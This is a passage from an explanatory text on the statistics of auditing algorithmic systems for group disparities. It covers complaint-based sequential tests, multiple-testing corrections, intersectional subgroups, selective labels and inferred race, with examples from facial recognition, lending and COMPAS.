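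Finding no harms is weakest as evidence about small groups. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, 100 of them from one minority, and makes no errors. The overall error rate is probably below 0.03%, but the rate for the minority could be as high as 3%. To show that each group's rate is below one in 1,000, the national limit for false alerts, an investigator needs to find no false alerts among 3,000 people from each group.

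A single harm is only slightly more informative. British rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a London trial and got one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The false-match rate is probably below about one in 100,000, but one case can't establish a disparity between groups. If the falsely matched person belonged to a group that made up 4% of the crowd, a binomial test would give a p-value of 0.04. That p-value would be meaningful only if the investigator had chosen the group before seeing the case, because everyone belongs to some small group.

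### From recorded errors to complaints

Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can count it. In a laboratory test with a watchlist of 18,000, Corsight's software falsely flagged one person in 5,700. Essex Police uses lists of about 2,000, so by the rule that errors grow in proportion to the size of the list, its 2,586,230 scans should have produced about 50 false alerts. The force recorded four. The software may count one person's face several times, and real watchlists differ from the laboratory's, which may explain some of the gap. But an officer can easily mistake a false alert for a correct one if nobody checks the person's identity. The force recorded its first false positive after officers approached someone and found they had the wrong person.

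A few cases can still reveal how errors happen. Essex learned more from examining its four errors than it could have from any calculation on so few. Two came from tiny watchlist images, one of them a thumbnail, and Essex then raised the minimum size for watchlist photographs.

Outside investigators usually know even less than the police, because they rely on complaints. Let one group's harm rate be *h* and the share of its harmed members who complain be *r*, and let *h′* and *r′* be the same quantities for everyone else. If the complaints come from *C* people in the group and *C′* others, out of *N* and *N′* people exposed, then on average

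$$\frac{C/N}{C'/N'} = \frac{h}{h'} \times \frac{r}{r'}$$

The complaints reveal the product of two ratios, and the investigator wants only the first. If a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants, complaints can mislead in both directions:

| Group's harm rate, relative to others | Group's willingness to complain, relative to others | Group's share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 20% |
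| Double | Same | 33% |
| Double | Half | 20% |
| Same | Double | 33% |

The third row is a miss and the fourth is a false alarm. More complaints only make the wrong answer more certain.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test for this setting. As reports arrive one at a time, the test checks whether any group's share of them is too large for its share of the system's users. Investigators want to check after each report, but checking ten times during a study with an ordinary test at the 5% level raises the false-alarm rate to about 19%. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level however often investigators check.

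Such a test works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented. The investigator starts with a stake of 1. If the group makes up 20% of users and the test is designed to detect a doubled harm rate, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.67, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.83. If 20% of reports come from the group, the stake stays at 1 on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An investigator who sees it reach 20 can therefore reject the assumption at the 5% significance level.

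When everyone is equally willing to complain, this bet takes about 60 reports on average to detect a doubled rate. A bet designed for a tripled rate takes about 22, and one for a rate 1.5 times as high takes about 200. Testing several groups at once requires a threshold above 20. The Met's ten false alerts would be enough to signal a disparity if *s* were 27%, because a bet on a doubled rate would have turned a stake of 1 into about 23. If *s* were 40%, the stake would have reached only 9.

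Dai and colleagues tested their method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects, where earlier research had already identified the groups that fared worse. In both cases, the method identified the same groups with a fraction of the data used in the earlier research. The mortgage records contain refusals, not complaints, so that experiment tests the statistics more than the assumption about who reports harm.

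The vaccine case shows why so little data can be enough. In 2021 the CDC found 40.6 reports of heart inflammation per million second doses of mRNA Covid vaccines among males aged 12 to 29, and 4.2 per million among females of the same age. If both groups had received equal numbers of doses, about 91% of the reports would have come from males, and a well-chosen bet would have needed only about eight reports to detect the imbalance. Differences in reporting could explain the whole imbalance only if young men were about ten times as likely as young women to report the condition, which seems unlikely because it often puts people in hospital.

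The method can provide evidence of harm only under certain conditions on reporting behaviour. The simplest is that the group isn't more willing to report than others. If investigators think the group could be up to 1.5 times as willing, they can require its complaint rate to be significantly more than 1.5 times that of others. For a group with 20% of users, that means testing against a share of complaints of about 27% instead of 20%. This margin protects against false alarms, but it makes real disparities harder to detect and doesn't account for harmed people who don't report.

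People harmed by AI decisions are often unlikely to complain. A rejected job applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, or that someone similar got an interview. Garbett asked for Londoners to receive a record when a facial recognition alert leads to a stop, and the Mayor replied that police don't have to make one. A wanted man whom the cameras miss won't complain at all, so complaints could never have revealed the gap in true positives in Essex. Conversely, after a campaign about one group, its members may complain more often even though the system hasn't changed.

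### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug and vaccine agencies have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, companies and patients send them reports of illnesses that followed a treatment, but nobody knows what fraction of cases go unreported, and that fraction varies widely. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events*, estimated that the American vaccine system received reports of 72% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but of less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. People report serious and unusual events far more often than minor ones.

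Regulators get round the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose that 10 of the 200 reports about a drug mention liver failure, and that 500 of the 50,000 reports about all other drugs do. The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\frac{10/200}{500/50{,}000} = 5$$

Liver failure is five times as common among reports about this drug as among reports about other drugs. If doctors are generally keen to report problems with the drug, that raises both its liver failure reports and its total reports, so the effect cancels out. In *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) treated a combination of drug and reaction as a signal worth investigating if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4.

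An investigator could apply the same idea to complaints about a lender. Suppose group B sends 33% of the complaints about refused loans and 33% of the complaints about the lender's app crashing. The group probably complains more readily in general, and its share of the refusal complaints is no evidence of unequal refusals. If it sends only 20% of the crash complaints, the odds that a refusal complaint comes from group B are twice the odds for a crash complaint. This comparison accounts for the group's general willingness to complain, provided that crashes affect everyone equally and that the group isn't especially willing to complain about refusals. The second condition could easily fail if people expect discrimination in lending but not in software faults.

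Regulators usually treat a signal as a reason to collect better data, and in 1999 they acted before the reports alone showed an excess of cases. The CDC had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine, and 12 of the cases began within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 babies a year, about 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose.

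The CDC had received 12 reports of intussusception in vaccinated babies, fewer than the 15 expected, but it knew that its system received only some of the cases and that early results from other studies also pointed to a raised risk. In July it recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) then compared babies who had intussusception with similar babies who didn't. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times the normal level between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. An investigator who had tested only whether reports exceeded the expected number would have missed this risk.

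## What happens when many subgroups are searched?

A p-value is reliable only for a comparison that the investigator chose before seeing the data. Anyone who holds a lender's records can compare applicants by race, sex, age, region and every combination of these, and then report the most striking gap. Suppose the lender's system treats everyone equally and the investigator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

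$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If an investigator runs 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no subgroup is actually harmed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, and the average number is two. If the groups overlap, as women and women over 50 do, false alarms tend to occur together. That usually lowers the chance of getting any, but the average number stays the same.

Investigators often run more tests than they realise. Comparing approvals, interest rates and waiting times for four groups, first over a year and then over the latest six months, takes 24 tests, even if the published article mentions only one. Trying several cut-offs on a risk score adds more. A newsroom that checks 20 companies and writes only about the one with a significant gap has also run 20 tests, but its readers don't know about the other 19. Operators can search for favourable results too. Ferrara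 and colleagues warn that an auditor can choose whichever fairness measure suits their goals and so hide a real bias.

### Harm at the intersections

Testing only a few large groups reduces false alarms but can miss serious harm. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a population is split equally by race and sex, and a system approves only Black men and white women.

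| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a system refuses every Black woman and every white man, separate audits by race and by sex can both find no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it. They found that standard machine-learning methods can produce similar violations on real data.

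Checking intersections of characteristics means checking many groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations of three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, excluding age. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly across these subgroups, each would average fewer than four people.

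An audit also cannot demand equal treatment for every group that someone might define. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so they limit audits to groups defined by simple rules about protected characteristics. Defining a group by the errors themselves would repeat the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

### Forty subgroups, one of them with 100 people

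Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and an investigator divides them by five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands into 40 subgroups. One subgroup has only 100 people. The system approves 40% of them and 50% of everyone else.

If the investigator tested only this subgroup, they would need about 190 of its members for 80% power, by the usual sample-size formula. With 100 members, the power would be 53%. But the investigator is testing 40 subgroups and has to allow for about two false alarms.

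The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each subgroup's p-value now has to fall below 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. An observed gap has to be 3.23 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the number of people needed from the subgroup becomes

$$\frac{(3.23+0.84)^2\times 0.24}{0.10^2}\approx 400$$

Correcting for the number of subgroups searched roughly doubles the required sample. The sample then grows slowly as more subgroups are added, because the tails of a normal curve fall so steeply that a slightly higher threshold removes most of the remaining false alarms.

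| Independent tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Sample needed after correction, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 times |
| 40 | 87% | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 99% | 2.4 times |
| 2,592 | almost 100% | 3.3 times |

Small subgroups make disparities much harder to detect than the correction for multiple tests does. If the investigator split the 10,000 applicants into two halves and ran one test, the smallest detectable disparity would be about 3 percentage points. For the subgroup of 100, it is about 14 points without any correction and about 19 points after correcting for 40 tests. The smaller subgroup makes the smallest detectable disparity almost five times as large, and the correction multiplies it by only another 1.4.

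If an investigator can't collect more data, the correction cuts the chance of detecting the 10-point gap in the subgroup of 100 from 53% to 12%. Skipping the correction wouldn't solve the problem, because a flag on this subgroup would then be hard to tell apart from the two expected false alarms. The investigator therefore can't determine whether the system harms this subgroup without more data or evidence about how the system makes its decisions.

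Kearns and colleagues handle small subgroups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. Chance swings in tiny groups then barely matter, and the data needed to audit every combination of *d* yes-or-no characteristics grows only in proportion to *d*, although the number of combinations doubles with each added characteristic. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups, which often include the people the audit is meant to protect. In the example, the subgroup of 100 is 1% of the applicants, so its 10-point gap counts as 0.1 points. Even if the system refused all 100, the gap would count as only 0.5 points and pass an audit with a 1-point tolerance. The weighting also discourages an operator from collecting data on minorities, because the same gap counts for more when the group makes up more of the sample.

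Himmelreich and colleagues suggest two alternative tests, the optimist's and the pessimist's, of whether a system performs well enough for every group, instead of equally well. The optimist's test presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, so small subgroups and corrections for multiple testing both make it easier for the system to pass. The pessimist's test presumes that it doesn't, so a subgroup of 100 counts against an operator that hasn't gathered enough evidence about it.

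### What each correction guarantees

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests to 5%, whether or not the groups overlap. This standard is demanding, and an investigator who has found ten real disparities might gladly accept one false one alongside them if it meant missing fewer real ones.

The alternative is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The investigator ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable share *q* and finds the largest rank *k* for which

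$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The investigator then flags the subgroups ranked 1 to *k*. Suppose the seven smallest p-values among the 40 subgroups are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.011, 0.02 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the investigator would flag all seven, and with Bonferroni only one. With *q* at 5%, the thresholds for the first five ranks are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625. The fourth p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so the procedure flags four subgroups.

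Controlling the false-discovery rate at 5% comes much closer to ensuring that 95% of findings are real than a 5% significance level does, but only as an average over many audits. An audit that flags nothing counts as having no false discoveries, so the share of false findings can exceed 5% among audits that do flag something. If a system has no disparities, every flag is false, and the procedure ensures only that at most 5% of audits flag anything.

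### Flagging some groups and clearing others

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider it less serious to wrongly flag a group as harmed than to wrongly certify that a system performs adequately for that group. Their method therefore limits the expected share of flags that are false (the false-discovery rate) and the chance of issuing even one false certificate. It needs the system's decisions and the true outcomes for a set of cases, but no access to the model.

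The method uses bootstrapping to estimate how much each group's gap varies by chance. It uses that estimate to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the group's gap is within a chosen tolerance. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values to select which groups to flag.

Cherian and Candès applied this to ProPublica's COMPAS data, with 6,781 defendants and about 50 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups with a false-positive rate at least 5 points above average, and allowed a false-discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged younger Black defendants, as expected, but also nearly every group of defendants under 25. They then tested the reliability of a high-risk score, the measure Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS in a dispute where both sides had concentrated on race. The method flagged women, women under 25 and white women under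 25, for whom a high-risk score was at least 5 points less reliable than average.

Certifying groups requires confidence bounds that all hold at once. One way to get them is to take many bootstrap samples and find the largest deviation from the original estimate in any group in each sample. The 95th percentile of those deviations sets the margin for every group. Because the margin comes from the actual records, it accounts for overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. Cherian and Candès also rescale the deviations by group size, because otherwise the volatile gaps of the smallest groups would make the bounds too wide to be useful. The method can handle infinitely many groups if simple enough rules define them.

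The guarantees are only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit on the chance of at least one false certificate, the actual chance was between 12.5% and 17% for samples of 100 to 800, and fell below 10% only with samples of 1,600.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) make a similar distinction in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, proposing a strict test for formally declaring that a disparity exceeds a tolerance and more sensitive tests for early warning. The sensitive tests miss fewer excessive disparities but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. An outside investigator could use a sensitive test to decide which groups to study further and the strict test to decide what to publish.

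The subgroups a search flags aren't necessarily the ones the system treats worst. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) simulated audits of medical risk models for 16 diseases, comparing patients along 15 characteristics such as income and insurance status. For each characteristic, it counted the diseases that showed a significant disparity. The correlation between that count and the size of the gap was 0.56, rising to 0.78 when each gap was divided by the smallest gap the data could detect. The patients were artificial, but in any search a moderate gap in a large group can be easier to detect than a severe gap in a small one.

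### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Journalists often lead with the biggest gap they found. That number is biased upwards, because the groups at the extremes are partly there by luck. Suppose 40 subgroups have 250 applicants each and the system approves exactly half of every subgroup in the long run. Each observed approval rate has a standard error of 3.2 points. Among 40 such rates, the highest is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true value and the lowest about 2.2 below it, so an investigator should expect them to be about 57% and 43%. That is a 14-point gap, and a ratio of 0.76 that fails the four-fifths rule, even though the system approves every subgroup at the same long-run rate.

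In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six common measures of disparity across groups, including the largest gap and the average deviation. They divided 5,000 simulated people equally into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. An audit could therefore find more disparity across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups even if the true disparities were the same.

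They recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. If group *k*'s rate has a standard error of $\sigma_k$ and there are *K* groups, then

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

For the 40 equal subgroups, the observed variance would average about 10 squared percentage points and the correction would also be about 10, which leaves about zero. Confidence intervals need a second correction because bootstrapping resamples data that already contain chance variation and adds more. In 1,000 simulations with equal performance in every group, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

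Lum and colleagues then audited a model that predicts income from census records, using eight age groups and five racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's true-positive rate varied by age and race, but the corrected intervals included zero variation. That doesn't show that the model was fair, since the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes another summary, which counts only the part of each gap that chance can't plausibly explain. A 12-point gap with a confidence interval from 3 to 21 points adds 3 points to the total, and a gap whose interval includes zero adds nothing. This limits how much noise can inflate the total, but it also leaves out real gaps in small groups when their intervals include zero.

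### Significant results from small samples

Significant results from a single comparison also tend to exaggerate the gap when the sample is small. Suppose the lender's true approval rates are 50% and 45%, and the investigator has 100 decisions per group. The standard error is 7 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it is about 14 points or more, and an accurate estimate of the 5-point gap would not be significant. The investigator has an 11% chance of a significant result, and the observed gap in those results averages 17 points, more than three times the true gap. In about one significant result in 30, the group with the lower true approval rate appears to have the higher one.

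In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the true effect. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below about 50%, and below 10% significant estimates often point in the wrong direction too. In one of their examples, a study of 2,972 Americans found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). A difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant, but earlier research suggested a true difference well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant estimate would be eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

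Gelman and Carlin recommend running this calculation after a significant result as well as before a study. The plausible effect size comes from outside information instead of the study's own estimate, which avoids the circularity that makes retrospective power figures useless. Someone investigating an AI system could take the effect size from audits of similar systems, although published audits may exaggerate effects as well. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated clinical trials and found much the same pattern. Significant results overstated the effect by 13% on average at 80% power and nearly threefold at 10% power. At 10% power, more than nine in ten significant estimates in the right direction were over twice the true effect.

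*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and that it is better to test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. An investigator who uses a tolerance already does this. The test prevents trivial gaps from counting as findings, but when power is low, an estimate that passes it is still likely to be too high. The headline should therefore give the whole confidence interval. In the lender example, an observed gap of 15 points would have an interval from about 1 to 29.

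### Testing the tip on fresh data

Epidemiologists who investigate cancer clusters recommend using the first cases to form a hypothesis and testing it on new ones. The same advice applies to a pattern found through a search, a complaint or a leaked spreadsheet. Eight of the ten false alerts from London's live facial recognition were for Black people, which suggests a disparity. Outside investigators could test for it in later false alerts if the police published the ethnicity of the people flagged.

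Investigators can retest flagged subgroups on a fresh sample. Suppose the search of 40 subgroups flags three, including the one with 100 people. The investigator then corrects for three tests instead of 40, so about 250 new decisions from that subgroup are enough to detect a 10-point gap, compared with 400 in a single corrected search. The new estimate also isn't inflated, as long as the investigator reports it whether or not it is significant. Fresh data can come from decisions made in the following months, another branch that uses the same system, or new test inputs.

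An investigator who has no new data can split the existing records, using one part to discover groups, as Cherian and Candès suggest, and the other to test them. A regression tree could find the groups by repeatedly dividing people according to whichever characteristic best separates high error rates from low ones. All of one person's records have to go into the same part, or the test data will partly repeat the data used to find the groups.

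Splitting the data, with one half used to search for subgroups and the other to retest them, lowers the chance of detecting a real gap. Suppose a subgroup has 400 of the 10,000 applicants and a 10-point gap. A Bonferroni-corrected test of all 40 subgroups on the full data detects the gap 78% of the time. If the investigator instead searches one half at the 5% level and retests three flagged subgroups on the other, the chance of detecting the gap at both stages is about 54%. When the investigator can list the subgroups beforehand, using all the data and correcting for every test is therefore better. Splitting is useful for subgroups that only the data could suggest. Neither method can fix a biased sample, such as a file of reader complaints, because each half has the same bias as the whole.

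A written plan with a verifiable date shows which groups the investigator listed beforehand. It names the groups, the outcome, the cut-off, the period, the test and the smallest gap that would matter. The investigator can establish the date, for instance, by depositing the plan with a third party before opening the records. Gelman and Carlin consider it unreasonable to expect investigators to foresee every analysis, since discovering unexpected patterns is an important part of the work. An unplanned finding can still go into the report, labelled as a lead.

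Even an investigator with no plan and no spare data can report every comparison, as Ferrara and colleagues and Jaksic and colleagues urge, so that readers can make their own correction. If the investigator reports that seven of 40 subgroups had p-values below 0.05, readers know that about two would be expected by chance, and that seven or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the tests were independent. Some of the seven disparities are therefore probably real, although the count doesn't show which. If the investigator names only the worst subgroup, readers can't tell whether any others had p-values below 0.05.

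## What can auditors, journalists and insiders each see, and what do they miss?

Retesting a suspicious subgroup requires access to decisions, and investigators differ greatly in what they can get. Auditors mostly rely on query access or on records the operator agrees to hand over. Journalists combine public records, freedom-of-information releases, volunteers' experiences and leaked files. Insiders can often read the operator's full logs, but they need permission to analyse them and may lose their jobs if they publish what they find.

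### Three investigations

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online lending platform with unusually broad access. The platform gave them 79,251 personal loans from 2019 with each month's repayments, 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals, and every variable that its underwriting model used. It withheld the model's risk score, so the auditors had to train their own model on the same variables to learn how well the platform judged risk. The repayments and refusals came from different years, so no single data set covered both.

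Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years trying to get less than that from Sweden's social insurance agency, which used machine learning to pick benefit claimants for fraud investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency refused even to say how many people the algorithm had flagged, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. The journalists finally obtained aggregate outcomes for a sample of flagged cases, with the claimants' demographic characteristics. Amnesty International explains that they could get these only because a government inspectorate had already requested the same data. Eight outside experts, including Chouldechova, reviewed parts of the design, method or results (*How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*). Computer Weekly reports that the agency has since suspended the system.

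A journalist who has only the flagged cases can check whether flags are equally reliable for each group, which was Northpointe's measure for COMPAS. To compute ProPublica's measure, the false-positive rate, the journalist also needs to know how many innocent people in each group the system did not flag. Tables that report results separately by sex and by country of birth, for example, can hide a disparity that affects only women born in certain countries.

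Insiders at Facebook had far more data. In 2019 its researchers tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that the rules would disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black about 50% more often than those of users who seemed white. By the formula for rare harms, about 200 disabled accounts are enough to detect a ratio of 1.5. A platform of Instagram's size would produce that many very quickly, so sample size was unlikely to be the obstacle. Managers told the researchers to stop studying racial bias, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. Facebook then launched a modified version of the rules without letting the researchers test it, and called their original method flawed (The Daily Beast).

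Facebook's auditors knew less than its employees. According to Press Herald, the independent civil rights auditors the company hired in 2018 later said that nobody had told them the details of internal research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities.

Insiders have more authority where the law expects them to look for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test their models. Every lender in the study subject to fair-lending law had a team for this. The teams typically rank models by risk, and some sort variables into a red list of those banned from models, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear link to creditworthiness. But a team's influence often depended on how well it handled competing business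 incentives.

### Who is missing from the file

Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants from group A and 40% of applicants from group B. An investigator can easily end up with a file in which group B's approval rate is also 50%.

A newspaper that asks readers how their loan applications went can miss a real gap in approval rates, or find one that doesn't exist, if the outcome affects who replies. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and group A's replies reflect its true rate. If approved members of group B are 1.5 times as likely to reply as refused ones, half of the group's replies will report an approval, and the gap will disappear. If the lender instead approves half of each group, but refused members of group B are twice as likely to reply as approved ones, only 33% of the group's replies will report an approval. With 385 replies from each group, that false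 17-point gap would be almost five standard errors from zero.

The operator can produce the same result by choosing which records to share. If it classes 20 of group B's 60 refusals as incomplete applications and leaves them out, 40 approvals and 40 refusals remain. This may not be deliberate. Chien and colleagues attribute the gaps in what companies give to enforcement agencies to poor documentation as well as strategic withholding. But leaving out incomplete applications can hide unexplained denials. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that US lenders often gave "incomplete application" as the reason for denying minority applicants when recorded risk factors couldn't explain the denial.

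People who never apply are missing too. If 20 of the 60 expect a refusal and stay away, the lender's complete records will show 40 approvals and 40 refusals. That 50% approval rate is correct for applicants but may not answer the investigator's question. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the same problem for hiring, where an investigator could judge a system on the people who applied to one company or on everyone who applied for similar jobs. In a 2019 survey that Bhutta and colleagues cite, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white ones to fear being denied credit. If the lender put people off, their absence is part of the harm. Bhutta and colleagues looked for signs that mortgage lenders discouraged minorities from applying and found no clear evidence.

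In all of these cases, ten times as many records would show the same split. Only outside information can reveal the people missing from the file. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to report their applications with the applicants' race, so an auditor can compare a lender's sample with its public totals. Most other lenders and employers publish nothing comparable.

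### Income, debt and other missing factors

A complete file can still mislead if it lacks the factors behind the decisions. Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants with higher incomes and 30% of those with lower incomes, whatever their group. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have higher incomes, the approval rates are

$$0.5\times70\%+0.5\times30\%=50\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\times70\%+0.75\times30\%=40\%$$

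An investigator who can't see incomes will find a ten-point gap, although the lender treats people with the same income alike.

In American mortgage lending, the measured gap between Black and white denial rates has depended heavily on which factors researchers could see. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Recent studies that lacked credit scores and other key factors estimated gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues had confidential data on credit scores, debts, loan size and the recommendations of automated underwriting software that cannot use race. After adjusting for these, they found a gap of 2 points.

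The researchers argue that unrecorded factors explain part of even that gap. The race-blind software itself approved Black applicants less often than white ones with the same recorded figures, so the groups probably differed in something the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. Lenders with the loosest standards also had almost no unexplained gap, which fits this account. But adjustment doesn't always remove a disparity. A well-known study of mortgage decisions in the early 1990s had similarly detailed data and still found a gap of about 8 percentage points.

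If a model doesn't use race, an auditor whose regression includes every input will find no effect of race, because two applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions. Coots and colleagues point out that such a model can still treat a group unfairly if it misjudges that group's risk. An audit with full access and complete adjustment would therefore clear every race-blind model, including unfair ones.

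They compared profits instead. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. The platform's model had overestimated women's risk, so women paid too much, and it had underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who got relatively favourable terms. Raw interest rates could easily have suggested that Black borrowers got unfavourable terms, because the platform set higher target returns for them on average. The profit test misses people the platform refused, because they generate no profits to compare.

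### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call this blind spot the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose true outcome anyone learns. It makes some measures of harm impossible to compute, however large the sample. Out of 100 applicants in group B, the lender approved 40, of whom 32 repaid, and refused 60. The false-negative rate, meaning the share of applicants who would have repaid but were refused, is zero if none of those 60 would have repaid and 65% (60 out of 92) if all of them would have. In group A, where 40 approved applicants repaid and the lender refused 50, the rate could be anything from zero to 56%.

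The gap in false-negative rates could therefore be anywhere from 56 percentage points in one direction to 65 in the other. If we make the plausible assumption that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones, 80% of whom repaid, the upper limits on those rates fall only to 50% for group A and 60% for group B.

Comparing approval rates doesn't require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. To compare error rates, a lender can train a model to predict those missing outcomes. But the model learns from approved applicants, who may differ from refused ones in ways the records don't capture. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if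 the people a court denied bail would not have reoffended.

Default rates among approved borrowers are easy to observe, but they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same standard to both. Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. Half of the approved borrowers in group A have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. In group B, a quarter have a 2% risk and three-quarters have an 8% risk, so 6.5% default. An investigator comparing these rates might wrongly conclude that the lender had applied a looser standard to group B.

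### Guessing who belongs to which group

US law generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages. Many operators outside lending also lack this information. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that most institutions that audit their own systems lack complete demographic data. Investigators, regulators and operators therefore often use an inferred group label, which is a guess based on other information about the person.

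The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a surname *s* and a place of residence *g* to estimate how likely someone is to belong to each racial group. For any two groups, it takes the odds among people with that surname and multiplies them by the ratio of the shares of each group that live in that place:

$$\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid s,g)}{P(\text{white}\mid s,g)}=\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid s)}{P(\text{white}\mid s)}\times\frac{P(g\mid\text{Black})}{P(g\mid\text{white})}$$

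Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. The surname gives even odds and the neighbourhood triples them, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. US regulators relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses could support such serious penalties. Meta agreed to use a version of this method to check who sees housing advertisements, under a settlement that Chien and colleagues describe.

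Wrong guesses mix the groups together. Suppose that 80% of the people labelled as group B really belong to it, and that 90% of those labelled as group A do. The investigator would measure approval rates of

$$0.8\times40\%+0.2\times50\%=42\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times50\%+0.1\times40\%=49\%$$

so the 10-point gap shrinks to 7 points. In general, if a share α of one label and a share β of the other are wrong, then

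$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}$$

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives this result in this form, based on a model of label errors in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). Because the required sample depends on the square of the gap, a gap that appears at 70% of its true size takes about twice as much data to detect. For the lender, the required sample rises from 385 to about 790 decisions per group. Collecting more data restores the investigator's statistical power, but the estimated gap stays at 7 points.

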